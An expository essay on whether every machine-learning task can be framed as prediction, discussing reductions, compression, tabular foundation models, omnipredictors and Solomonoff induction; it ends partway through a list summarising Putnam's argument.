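# Whether every learning task can be framed as a prediction task, and what follows if it can

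## What does it mean to frame a learning task as prediction?

Machine learning is the part of computer science that deals with programs that get better at something through experience. Its tasks include reading handwriting, judging the risk of a loan, playing checkers, and answering questions in plain English. One hypothesis holds that every learning task, however different it looks from the others, is a task of predicting data the learner has not yet seen, and that a sufficiently powerful predictive model could therefore learn anything.

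Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any problem of inductive inference (drawing conclusions from observations) "can be considered or converted to a sequence prediction problem". Hutter's earlier *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* puts it more bluntly: "All induction problems can be phrased as sequence prediction tasks." The reasoning is that nobody can change what has already happened, so conclusions about the data in hand matter only for what they imply about data still to come, including data about past events that nobody has found out about yet.

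Induction is narrower than learning, though. Someone who learns checkers draws conclusions from past games but also has to choose moves, and it is not obvious that the argument covers choosing moves.

### Learning tasks and prediction tasks

The usual definition of learning comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience (Imperial College London, *Definitions of Machine Learning*). Lecturers at the University of Texas at Austin apply this definition to checkers, where the task is to play the game, the measure is the percentage of wins against an arbitrary opponent, and the experience is practice games that the program plays against itself. So a learning task consists of a source of experience, something to do, and a measure of how well the learner does it.

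A prediction task is a learning task in which the learner states a value, or a set of probabilities, for data it has not seen, and its score depends on what those data turn out to be. Checkers as just described is not a prediction task, because the program outputs moves and no record of correct moves exists to check them against.

When a learner predicts probabilities, the standard score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. Suppose a language has only three words, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.89 of coming next. Its loss is 6.64 bits if the first word comes next, 3.32 if the second does, and 0.17 if the third does. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a loss of 1.58 bits whichever word comes. Even a perfect predictor may not reach zero loss.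 If the first model's probabilities are correct, the lowest achievable average is about 0.55 bits per word, and no model can improve on that without new information.

Textbooks sort learning tasks by what the learner is given. In supervised learning, it is given inputs paired with correct outputs and must supply the outputs for new inputs. Barto and Dietterich's *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* gives the example of reading printed characters from small images, with 95 possible answers. Self-supervised learning uses no human labels and takes its right answers from the raw data, typically by hiding the next piece. CompCogNeuro's *Predictive learning* explains that large language models learn mainly this way, by predicting the next word of a text. In unsupervised learning there are no right answers, and the learner looks for structure, such as groups of customers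 who buy similar things.

Reinforcement learning means learning from scores given to the learner's own actions, without being shown the right action. Barto and Dietterich compare it to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. Each reading shows how good the signal is where you are, but not where to go for a better one.

Supervised and self-supervised learning are prediction tasks already. The hypothesis has its work to do on the rest.

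### Is prediction just a subset of learning?

The hypothesis is that every learning task can be turned into a prediction task, even if it does not have that form now. One objection is that prediction is only one part of learning, so a claim about all learning tasks must be false or a tautology. That objection applies to the form tasks have now, not to whether they can be converted.

Any question with a finite list of possible answers can be answered by a series of yes/no questions, even though yes/no questions are only a subset of all questions. For example, "Which of these 95 characters is this?" is not a yes/no question, but seven yes/no questions are always enough to answer it, because seven answers can distinguish 128 cases and twenty can distinguish more than a million.

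It matters whether a conversion exists and what it preserves. The seven questions work because there is a recipe for splitting the list in half each time and the answers are always right. If the answers are wrong one time in twenty, the conversion still exists, but all seven are right only about 70 per cent of the time, so a small error rate on each question becomes a large one on the whole task.

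Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth gave one precise account of what a conversion between learning problems should preserve, and *Pac-learning Recursive Logic Programs* uses it. Their scheme translates every example of an old problem into an example of a new one, so that the example falls under the old concept exactly when its translation falls under some matching new concept. Translating an example must take only polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the example's length. The matching concept must exist, but nobody needs to be able to compute it, because the learner translates only examples. To classify an old example, the learner translates it, applies the predictor for the new problem, and uses the predictor's answer. This doesn't produce a description of the old concept in its own terms, so somebody who wanted the rule itself may not get it.

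Barto and Dietterich explain that any supervised learning task can be converted into a reinforcement learning task by treating small losses as large rewards. Of converting reinforcement learning tasks into supervised ones, they write, "In general, there is no way to do this." Supervised learning aims to reconstruct a whole function, while a person looking for a phone signal wants only the place where it is best. Whether this contradicts the hypothesis that every learning task can be framed as prediction depends on what a conversion must accomplish.

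### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest form of the claim, *restatement*, is that a learning task can be written as a question about what comes next. Rathmanner and Hutter do this for classification by writing the labelled examples in a row (item, class, item, class), putting the new item at the end, and asking for the next entry. Estimating a number instead of a class works the same way. It is hard to think of a task that cannot be restated like this. Even "what is a good move here?" becomes a question about the next entry in an imagined record of good moves, although restating the task does not supply that record.

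A learning task can nearly always be restated as prediction, so restating it helps rather little. Rathmanner and Hutter warn that "a simple formulation does not imply a simple solution", and mention weather and stock prices, which are already prediction problems and are still very hard.

Reframing a task as sequence prediction can also lose a guarantee, as Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane show in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). The best-known theorem in favour of sequence prediction concerns Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, which weighs every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs. The theorem assumes that a computable process generates the entire sequence. In image classification, only the labels need to follow a rule, and the images may come from anywhere, so the assumption may fail when images and labels are combined into one sequence. One version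 of the predictor can then go wrong even on sequences in which every second bit copies the bit before it. A different version succeeds, but showing this required a new proof, on a question that experts had failed to resolve for six years.

A *reduction* is stronger because it comes with a proof that a predictor with small error yields a solution to the original task with a stated error bound. Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Reductions that Really Work*, give the standard example, which is a variant of the yes/no trick. To choose among *k* classes, train one predictor per class to answer whether an item belongs to it, then pick the class whose predictor outputs yes. If the predictors err at an average rate of *e*, the final choice errs at a rate of at most (*k* − 1)*e*. For 95 characters and an average error of 0.1 per cent, that is at most 9.4 per cent. If the data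 are so noisy that the predictors cannot get below about 2 per cent, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and no longer limits the error.

Perfect predictors can fail here too, if each one only answers yes or no for a single class. Suppose an image is ambiguous among three classes, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each class is less likely than not, so every predictor's best answer is "no". The program then has to pick at random and is wrong two times in three, whereas choosing the first class would be wrong 60 per cent of the time. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a fix that leaves the original task unchanged. The program asks each predictor for a probability instead of a yes or no, and chooses the class with the highest one. As the predictors approach the best possible, the final choice then does too.

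The strongest form is the *practical substitute*, in which training a predictor on obtainable data with a feasible amount of computation solves the task as well as methods made for it. File compression is a good test because it reduces to prediction about as cleanly as any task does. The task is to store a file in as few bits as possible and still recover it exactly. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) does this with arithmetic coding, which turns any predictor into a compressor. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1. If the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, a text that begins with A gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. If the model then gives I a probability of 0.6, a text that begins with AI gets 60 per cent of that interval, from 0.09 to 0.36, and so on to the end of the file. The width of the final interval is the probability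 that the model gave to the whole file. Naming a point inside an interval of width *w* takes about −log₂ *w* bits, so the compressed file's length is within a bit or so of the model's total log loss.

That argument establishes the reduction but leaves open how well a real model compresses data. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that was trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, an image format. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for FLAC, an audio format.

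But whoever unpacks the file needs the model as well. Llama 2, a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, squeezed a gigabyte of Wikipedia down to 8.9 per cent, where the ordinary compression program gzip reached 32.3. Count the model as part of the compressed file and the figure becomes 1,408.9 per cent, about fourteen times the size of the original. The predictor is either an excellent substitute or a hopeless one, depending on whether you already have the model lying around. (With far more data to compress, the cost of the model would matter less.)

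### What the second step needs

The second step of the hypothesis, which comes after "therefore", needs more than a restatement, because a restatement poses a question without giving a way to answer it. A reduction shows that the task is solved *if* the predictor's error is small. If "sufficiently powerful" means "has small error on any sequence it is given", the second step follows wherever a reduction exists, but we learn nothing about any model that someone could train. To be a claim about trainable models, the second step needs the practical substitute to be available for every task.

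The intuition in its favour is still strong. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) illustrates it with a sentence from a geometry proof that breaks off just before the name of a point. Any mathematician can guess that a symbol for a point comes next, but only a reader who knows the geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain which symbol. The paper concludes that a system which is very good at next-token prediction (giving probabilities for the next piece of a text from all the pieces before it) "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

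This seems right as a claim about very good predictors, if "understanding" is used loosely. It does not follow that training will produce such a predictor, and log loss gives some reason for caution. If one token in a thousand requires real geometry, and a model's loss on each of those tokens is 5 bits higher than necessary, its average loss rises by only 0.005 bits per token. A model can therefore have a low average loss and still do badly on the tokens that made the argument persuasive.

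The second step also requires that the answers leave traces in data the learner can get. Barto and Dietterich note that a training set of ordinary English characters will not contain Greek or Hebrew letters, so it offers no examples of what they look like. The phone is a harder case, because the reading at an unvisited spot does not exist until somebody walks there. And if the outcome depends on things that nobody recorded, even a more powerful model has a minimum error it cannot get below, like the perfect predictor in the three-word language.

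Even when the data contain the answer, computing it may take too long. A deterministic finite automaton, one of the simplest kinds of computer, reads a string one symbol at a time, moves among a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1994 that learning such machines from labelled strings is, in the worst case, as hard as breaking well-known ciphers such as RSA. Prediction might make this easier, because a next-symbol predictor can get feedback after every symbol rather than once per string.

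*Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) studies a learner that sees only accepted strings but is also told, at every point in a string, whether the string could stop there and which symbols could still lead to acceptance. The paper proves that regular languages remain hard to learn in general despite this extra feedback, though the feedback helps a great deal with some tasks. For example, learning a rule such as "the second bit is 1 and the fourth is 0" normally takes a number of examples proportional to the length of the strings, but with this feedback it takes only one.

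For automata, the proof adds one bit to each string. Any automaton that accepts or rejects strings of *N* bits can be turned into one for strings of *N* + 1 bits. The new automaton accepts every string that ends in 1, and accepts a string that ends in 0 only if the old one accepts the first *N* bits. Before the last bit, both symbols are always possible, whatever the old automaton was, so feedback on those predictions gives the learner no information about it. Only the last prediction is informative, because whether a 0 can come last depends on whether the old automaton accepts the first *N* bits. A fast learner for the prediction task would therefore be a fast learner for the original task, and would break the ciphers too. The proof applies to every learning method, including neural networks. The same three researchers had argued the opposite in a 2023 workshop paper, before they found the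 mistake.

This is a worst-case result, and it isn't specific to prediction, since no other method learns these automata quickly either. It narrows the hypothesis from "anything" to "anything that some method could learn with a practical amount of computation", which is probably what most of its supporters meant anyway.

Finally, someone or something has to use the predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter, who strongly favor prediction, suggest that optimal intelligence is optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making, so even in their view prediction is only one ingredient. In the phone example, a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision. To find the best spot, a caller could predict the signal everywhere and walk to the spot with the highest value. Barto and Dietterich observe that the forecast could be badly wrong nearly everywhere and still work, provided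 that it peaks in the right place. Conversely, a forecast that is exact at ninety-nine spots and far too high at the hundredth has a small average error, but it sends the caller to the hundredth.

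## Which tasks become prediction tasks once the data are rewritten?

Supervised tasks are already prediction tasks, so rewriting one as a sequence changes only its form. Doing this once by hand is still worthwhile because some trained models now take almost exactly this sequence as input.

### Classification and regression

Suppose somebody records the overnight temperature and whether a pipe froze. The records for four nights are −5 yes, 3 no, −2 yes and 8 no, and tonight's forecast is 1 degree. As a sequence, the data are −5, yes, 3, no, −2, yes, 8, no, 1, and the task is to predict the next item.

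Prediction here requires some assumption about how freezing depends on temperature. Suppose the pipe freezes whenever the temperature is below some whole number *t*, and every *t* from −9 to 10 is equally likely at the start. The nights at −5 and 3 leave the eight values from −4 to 3. The night at −2 removes three more and the night at 8 removes none, which leaves −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The pipe freezes at 1 degree only if *t* is 2 or 3, so the probability that the next entry is "yes" is 40 per cent.

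The predictor never chooses a threshold. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) describes this as a general feature of Bayesian prediction, which predicts the next symbol directly, "without the intermediate step of identifying" a model. Rathmanner and Hutter note that anyone who wants the underlying function can get it by asking the predictor about each possible input. In the pipe example, the answers fall from 100 per cent at −2 degrees to 80, 60, 40, 20 and then 0 at 3 degrees, a gradual slope that no single threshold would give. These answers are a better forecast than any one threshold, but they leave the threshold itself unknown.

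Regression works the same way, with a number in place of "yes" or "no". If the records gave litres of water leaked, the predictor would spread its probability over the possible amounts.

### Density estimation

Unsupervised tasks have no labels to predict, so the data must be rewritten to turn them into prediction tasks. The clearest example is density estimation, which means learning how probable each possible record is. A bank might use it to flag highly unusual transactions.

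The conversion is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole record is the probability of its first entry, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = P(*x*₁) · P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · P(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂)

If 60 per cent of borrowers own a home, 90 per cent of those have a job, and 95 per cent of those with both repay, then 51.3 per cent of all records are "home, job, repaid" (0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95). Each factor is a prediction of the next entry in the record, given any entries before it.

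Learning the distribution of whole records reduces well to predicting each entry from the ones before it. The log losses add up because the probabilities multiply, so a predictor that is 0.01 bits worse than the best possible on each of 20 columns is exactly 0.2 bits worse on whole records. The same predictor can also generate new records by drawing the first entry from its probabilities, then the second given the first, and so on.

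The true probabilities give the same product whichever column comes first, but a trained model's probabilities may not. A model might assign 0.6 to owning a home and 0.5 to having a job given a home, which makes the joint probability 0.3. It might also assign 0.4 to having a job and 0.7 to owning a home given a job, which makes it 0.28. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, met this problem when they used a table predictor for density estimation, and averaged the results over 24 column orders.

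### Tasks written as text

Language tasks differ more in their outputs. A translation is a sentence in another language, a summary is a shorter text, and an answer may be a single word. For years researchers built a separate kind of model for each task. In 2018 Bryan McCann and colleagues published decaNLP, which recast ten such tasks as question answering. A model received a passage and a question such as "What is the translation from English to German?" and had to produce the answer.

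OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019, did not use the fixed format. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2022), a blog summary of the GPT-2 paper of the same name, explains that ordinary language can specify the task, the input and the output in one sequence of symbols. To get a summary, Alec Radford and colleagues gave the model an article followed by "TL;DR:", which people online write before a summary, and let it continue the text.

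They argue that this should work because the supervised objective is the language-modelling objective evaluated on only part of the sequence. Training a model to answer questions minimises its loss on the answers, while training it to predict text minimises its loss on both the questions and the answers. A model that reaches the minimum on the whole sequence therefore also reaches it on the answers.

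The argument is correct, but it applies only at the minimum loss, which no real model reaches. As with the geometry proof, a model can have a low average loss but a high loss on the few tokens that matter, so the better of two text predictors may be worse at answering questions. Radford and colleagues wrote that the problem becomes whether anyone can optimise the language-modelling objective far enough in practice, and reported that learning tasks this way was much slower than with explicit supervision.

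Better optimisation would leave a further gap between predicting web text and answering questions correctly, because even a perfect predictor would predict the answers people write, including the wrong ones.

GPT-2's summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100. Google's T5, also from 2019, learned from labelled examples, but every task had text as its input and output. One was a regression task, rating the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5. The researchers rounded each rating to the nearest 0.2 and trained the model to write it as text, such as "2.6", which turned the regression into a choice among 21 strings. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and scored 81.5 on CoQA with no training on the task.

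Classification can also be turned into next-word prediction. A language model can classify a film review if we append "This film was" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "great" and "terrible". Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues calculated in 2021 how much classification error to expect from a next-word predictor used this way, as Wang (2026) recounts in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*. Their result applies to tasks that can be rephrased as completing a sentence.

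### Learning a new task from examples in the input

Placing a few solved examples before the question raised GPT-3's CoQA score from 81.5 to 85 without changing its parameters. The examples were part of the text the model had to continue, so the input had the form "item, answer, item, answer, new item", like the record of the frozen pipe. Researchers call this in-context learning.

GPT-3 acquired the ability to learn from examples in its input as a by-product of predicting text, whereas TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues describe, was built solely to do this. TabPFN takes a table in which some rows are labelled and others are not, and it outputs probabilities for all the missing labels in one pass, without any training on that table.

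TabPFN learned to do this from about 130 million artificial tables. To make each one, a program generates a random network of causes and effects and feeds random noise in at the top. The noise passes from node to node through small neural networks, decision trees and other functions, with more noise added along the way. The program then picks some nodes as the columns and one as the label, and may blank out some cells to imitate missing data. In training, the model is given a table with some labels hidden and predicts them, scored by log loss.

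Hollmann and colleagues explain that this works because a model that minimises log loss over all these tables learns to approximate Bayesian prediction, with the table-making program as its prior assumption. This is the pipe calculation on a much larger scale, with random causal networks in place of the 20 thresholds. Doing the calculation exactly would be infeasible, so the neural network learns to approximate the answer.

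The design also corrects a small flaw in the sequence form, which puts a table's rows in an order even though they usually have none. In TabPFN, each cell exchanges information with the other cells in its row and then with the cells in its column, so shuffling the rows makes no difference. Rows with missing labels can use information from the labelled rows but not from one another.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets, each with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The strongest competing method with default settings was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. On a scale where the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939 for classification and CatBoost averaged 0.752. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds per dataset on average, and it still outperformed the other methods when they had four hours of tuning. Its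 lead was smaller for regression, where it averaged 0.923 and CatBoost 0.872. However, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to make one prediction from a table of 10,000 rows, a thousand times as long as CatBoost. TabPFN has no separate training phase, so it has to process the labelled rows when it makes a prediction, though it can store the result and reuse it.

The original TabPFN handled 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from Prior Labs, the company behind the model, describes a version with 220 million parameters that handles a million rows and 6,000 columns. Its strongest variant ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark. It wins 96 per cent of its comparisons with the best method of a different kind, and 57 per cent with the best rival of the same kind, which builds on Google's TabFM. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026)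 applied the two latest versions in a field far from the usual benchmarks, again without training on the data, and needed a fraction of the time required to tune and fit XGBoost, another tree method. Other researchers have trained variants that estimate the effects of interventions.

For tables of moderate size, prediction from examples in the input is a practical substitute for methods made for the task, and usually a better one. *Beyond IID* (June 2026) tested models that predict this way on harder data. They did well with up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned traditional methods beat them on larger tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from a group that is not in the training rows, such as a different hospital. The paper concluded that these models are "not yet fully general for tabular data".

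Three months later TabPFN-3.5 took first place overall on the same benchmark. Carefully tuned conventional neural networks still lead on very large tables, on grouped data, and on tables where the test rows come from a later period, though Prior Labs finds that the last two leads disappear on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Part of the improvement probably came from the artificial tables, because Prior Labs changed the program to produce more grouped ones. A learner of this kind does well on the kinds of table its training covered, so someone has to think of those kinds in advance. These learners also don't always lead on small, practical problems. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) reports one such case.

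### From probabilities to decisions

All these conversions output a prediction, but the person with the task often wants a decision, and the most likely label can be the wrong one to act on. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of a disease, a missed case does 50 units of harm, and treatment does 1 unit whether or not the patient is ill. "Healthy" is the more likely label, but leaving the patient untreated does 5 units of harm on average (10 per cent of 50) and treating does 1, so the doctor should treat. Treatment is the better choice whenever the probability of disease is above 2 per cent.

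A classifier that outputs only the more likely label gives the same output for a patient at 1 per cent and a patient at 40 per cent, so the doctor can't tell which of them to treat. A predictor that outputs the probability keeps that information, and its predictions remain useful if the costs change. If side effects raised the cost of treatment to 10, the break-even point would rise to 20 per cent, and the doctor could use the same predictions but no longer treat patients below that point.

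In general, if the outcome is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and ℓ(*y*, *t*) is the loss from taking action *t* when the outcome is *y*, the best action is the one that minimises

*p* · ℓ(1, *t*) + (1 − *p*) · ℓ(0, *t*)

Predictions of numbers need the same care, because the best guess depends on the loss. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an outcome that is 0 with a probability of 40 per cent and is otherwise spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. If the loss is the squared error, the best guess is the mean, 0.54. (The paper prints 0.45, but 0.6 × 0.9 is 0.54.) If the loss is the absolute error, the best guess is the median, about 0.83. Neither number can be worked out from the other, so a model trained to give one can't supply the other. A model that gives probabilities for the whole range of outcomes lets its user calculate both.

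### One predictor for many losses

The formula above gives the best possible decision for every loss if we use the true probabilities. These are unknown, and Gopalan and colleagues point out that learning them from samples is impossible in general and ask how good a substitute has to be.

A predictor needs to be calibrated, but calibration alone doesn't ensure good decisions. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases where it predicts 10 per cent, about 10 per cent turn out positive, and likewise for its other predictions. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a fever. A fifth of the feverish patients are ill, and none of the others are. A predictor that gives everyone a 10 per cent chance of illness is perfectly calibrated. Because 10 per cent is above the break-even point, a doctor who relies on it treats all 1,000 patients, at a cost of 1,000. Treating only the patients with a fever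 costs 500 and misses nobody who is ill.

The problem is that fever still carries information about illness among patients who all received the same prediction. Multicalibration, a notion from research on fairness towards subgroups, rules this out. It requires that, among cases with the same prediction, the covariance between the outcome and the output of every rule in a chosen class of simple rules be close to zero. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. For fever and illness it is 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, and giving feverish patients a separate prediction removes it.

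The theorem of Gopalan and colleagues covers yes/no outcomes. Suppose a predictor gives each group of cases the average outcome in that group, and the covariances within groups average at most α for every rule in the class. Take any loss that is convex in the action (its graph never bulges upwards) and changes by at most *B* per unit of action. Then choosing actions by the formula, with the predictor's probabilities in place of the true ones, gives an average loss at most 2α*B* above that of the best rule in the class. This holds even if somebody picks that rule specially for the loss. A predictor with this property is an omnipredictor, and nobody needs to know the loss when training it. (For losses that change too fast at the extremes, such as the exponential loss, the bound has a further small term ε.)

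The proof compares the two strategies inside one group of cases with the same prediction:

1. Replace the rule's varying actions with two averages, one over the positive cases and one over the negative cases. Because the loss is convex, this can't make the rule do worse.
2. The rule's output barely covaries with the outcome inside the group, so the two averages are nearly equal. Merging them into one adds at most 2α*B* to the loss, averaged over all the groups.
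3. The rule now takes a single action throughout the group, and the formula already picks the best single action.

In the medical example, *B* is 49 because treating a sick patient changes the cost from 50 to 1. If α is 0.001, the doctor's average cost per patient is at most 0.098 above that of the best rule in the class. If α is 0.05, as in the fever example, the bound is 4.9, which is close to useless.

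This is about the best reduction one could hope for, but it has conditions. The predictor is compared only with the best rule in a chosen class, and that rule may be poor. Building the predictor requires an algorithm that can find a rule slightly better than guessing whenever the class contains a fairly good one. The guarantee can also fail when the loss is not convex. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three random bits and an outcome that is 1 when the number of ones is even. No weighted sum of the bits covaries with the outcome, so a predictor that always gives one half is perfectly multicalibrated for weighted sums. But if a non-convex loss converts a sum into a yes or no at a cut-off, a weighted sum can express the rule "at least two ones", which is right three times in four, while the constant predictor is right half the time.

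*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) explains a later theorem that does cover non-convex losses. The theorem requires calibration and multiaccuracy. A predictor is multiaccurate if its errors average out to zero against each test in a collection. For the three bits, the collection would have to include a test that the constant predictor fails, such as the cut-off rule, so the designer needs to know more about the losses beforehand.

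The original theorem also assumes that the total loss is a sum over separate cases. This fails for a hospital with ten beds and thirty patients, because admitting one patient means turning another away. The theorem also assumes that the action doesn't affect the predicted outcome, which is false for most tasks that require action.

For text, a more mundane obstacle is the number of possible outputs. The formula takes two short calculations when there are two possible actions, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words, and nobody can work out the expected loss of each. Even finding the most likely string is hard, although the chain rule makes it easy to compute the probability of any given one. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.6 as the first word and leads to ten equally likely sentences, while "A" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one. Picking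 the most likely word at every step gives a sentence with a probability of 0.06 and misses the one that starts with "A", which has a probability of 0.4.

### Clustering

Clustering, or sorting items into groups without being told what the groups are, is harder to convert into a prediction task than anything above, though prediction can help with it. Wang studies models that turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and use the embeddings to predict tokens from their contexts. He proves that if the predictions are accurate and the tokens are common enough, tokens that occur in similar contexts get embeddings that are close together, so a standard clustering method can recover groups of related tokens with a bounded error rate. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, he trained a small model only on next-token prediction, without group labels. The distances between the groups'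 embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how different their contexts were.

But prediction alone doesn't determine the embeddings. The model's probabilities depend only on products between a token's numbers and the context's numbers, so multiplying one coordinate of every token by ten and dividing the matching context coordinate by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose four tokens are at (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1). The closest pairs are the first with the second and the third with the fourth. If the second coordinate is stretched tenfold, the closest pairs become the first with the third and the second with the fourth, yet the log loss is the same once the context numbers are rescaled to match. Wang's guarantee requires regularity conditions that limit such stretching. He also argues that a model design that applies one block of computation repeatedly favours well-behaved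 embeddings, which would mean that the embeddings depend partly on the design.

The difficulty does not depend on neural networks. Suppose a shop has customers who are young or old and live in the north or the south, in four equal groups. All the southerners and none of the northerners buy sunscreen, and all the young customers and none of the old ones buy video games. The shop wants to divide its customers into two groups. Grouping by region predicts sunscreen purchases perfectly but leaves a 50% chance that any given customer buys video games, for a loss of 1 bit per customer. Grouping by age does the reverse and also loses 1 bit. A manager deciding where to put a warehouse needs the grouping by region, and one planning advertisements probably needs the grouping by age.

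A defender of the hypothesis can fairly reply that a learning task includes a measure of success, and "put these customers into two groups" doesn't have one. Once the manager says that the groups should help forecast delivery costs, clustering becomes a prediction task, and grouping by region is the better choice. That seems right, but it means the conversion has to start from a purpose that the sales records don't contain.

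## Could one predictor learn everything that is predictable?

The forecaster of frozen pipes weighed 20 possible thresholds and could not learn any rule outside that list. If the pipe froze only on windy nights, the forecaster would not have learned that rule from any number of records. Solomonoff's predictor, published in 1964, does the same calculation with every computer program in place of the 20 thresholds. It is the best theoretical support for the idea that a single predictor could learn anything.

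### Programs as hypotheses

On a computer that can run any program, each program can be written as a string of bits. Every program that prints 0s and 1s is a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves a program's weight.

Suppose the data so far are 010101. A 12-bit program prints 01 for ever, and a 16-bit program prints 01 three times and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 16 times the weight. If no other program fitted, the probability that the next bit is 0 would be 16/17, or about 94 per cent. If the next bit were 1, it would rule out the shorter program, and the longer one would then have all the weight.

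Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives the general definition. The weight of a string *x* is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with *x*:

M(*x*) = Σ 2^−length(*p*)

The sum leaves out any program that would still print *x* if the program's last bits were cut off, since otherwise it would count the same program many times. The predicted probability that a 1 comes next is M(*x*1)/M(*x*), the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

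The data may also come from a random source, such as a biased coin. Each hypothesis is then a program that calculates the source's probabilities, and a mixture of such programs' probabilities gives the same M up to a constant factor.

### The bound on its errors

Call the true source μ, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability and the true one for each symbol, square it, and add the squares for 0 and 1. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total over an infinite sequence is finite. Rathmanner and Hutter state the bound as

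total expected squared error < K(μ) ln 2 + a constant

For a source that a 100-bit program can describe, the total is at most 69.3 plus the constant. A prediction that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.02 to the total, so, leaving the constant aside, on average at most about 3,466 predictions can be that far off, even if the sequence never ends. For a source that needs a one-megabyte program, the total is at most 5.5 million.

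The proof uses the fact that the mixture M contains the true source with a weight of 2^−K(μ), so M gives every string at least 2^−K(μ) times its true probability. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of someone who knew the source by at most K(μ) bits, which is 100 here. A standard inequality then turns this bound on log loss into a bound on squared error, and the factor ln 2 comes from converting bits to natural logarithms.

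If the source involves no chance, the predictor can make at most 100 mistakes. Each time it gives the wrong bit the higher probability, it gives the right bit a probability of at most a half, which adds at least 1 bit to its total loss, and that total is at most 100 bits. This limit is close to the best possible, because for any predictor there is a source that prints 100 bits the predictor gets wrong, followed by zeros.

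Even a perfect forecaster makes mistakes on some sources. In *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, Hutter (2001) proves that the number of additional mistakes a universal predictor makes grows no faster than the square root of the number of unavoidable ones. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, if the best forecaster would make 100,000 mistakes in a million predictions, the universal predictor would make at most about 5,300 more.

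The source doesn't have to be computable, either. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows that the logarithm argument works on any sequence, with any predictor in the mixture in place of the true source. So if some computable predictor does well on a sequence, the mixture does nearly as well, wherever the sequence came from. It seems better to read "anything predictable" as any sequence that some computable predictor does well on than to require nature to be a computer program.

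### What the bound leaves open

A bound on the total error doesn't limit how late the errors can occur. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, notes that after a fixed number of observations the bound guarantees nothing about the next one. He also found that the predictor gives a higher probability to a break in the pattern when the number of observations so far has a short description. For example, it gives a higher probability to a 0 after a million 1s in a row than after 982,093 of them, though both probabilities are tiny, because a short program can print exactly a million 1s and then change.

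The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Hutter's example is a complicated image, a million bits long, that repeats forever. The bound allows about a million errors in total, although anyone who has seen the image a couple of times expects it again. A later theorem fixes this by counting only the information about the source that the past data don't already contain.

The constant depends on the choice of computer. A program for one machine can run on another through a translator, so if the translator is 1,000 bits long, the bound rises by about 693. This hardly matters over a long enough sequence, but Hutter concedes that the predictions can be arbitrary when the sequence is shorter than the translator. He proposes putting all our existing scientific knowledge before the data so that the sequence is never short.

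The largest problem is that no computer can calculate M. You could run all the programs side by side and add the weight of each one when its output matches the data, and the total would approach M(*x*) from below. But some programs keep running without printing anything, and there is no general way to tell which of them will eventually print a match. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so a prediction from an unfinished calculation may be too high or too low, and nobody can tell by how much.

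### Every computable predictor fails on something

Perhaps a cleverer design could keep the guarantee and still run on a computer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam ruled this out in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument:

1. Take any predictor that a computer can run.
2. Ask it for the probability that the first bit is 1. Write down whichever bit it considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie.
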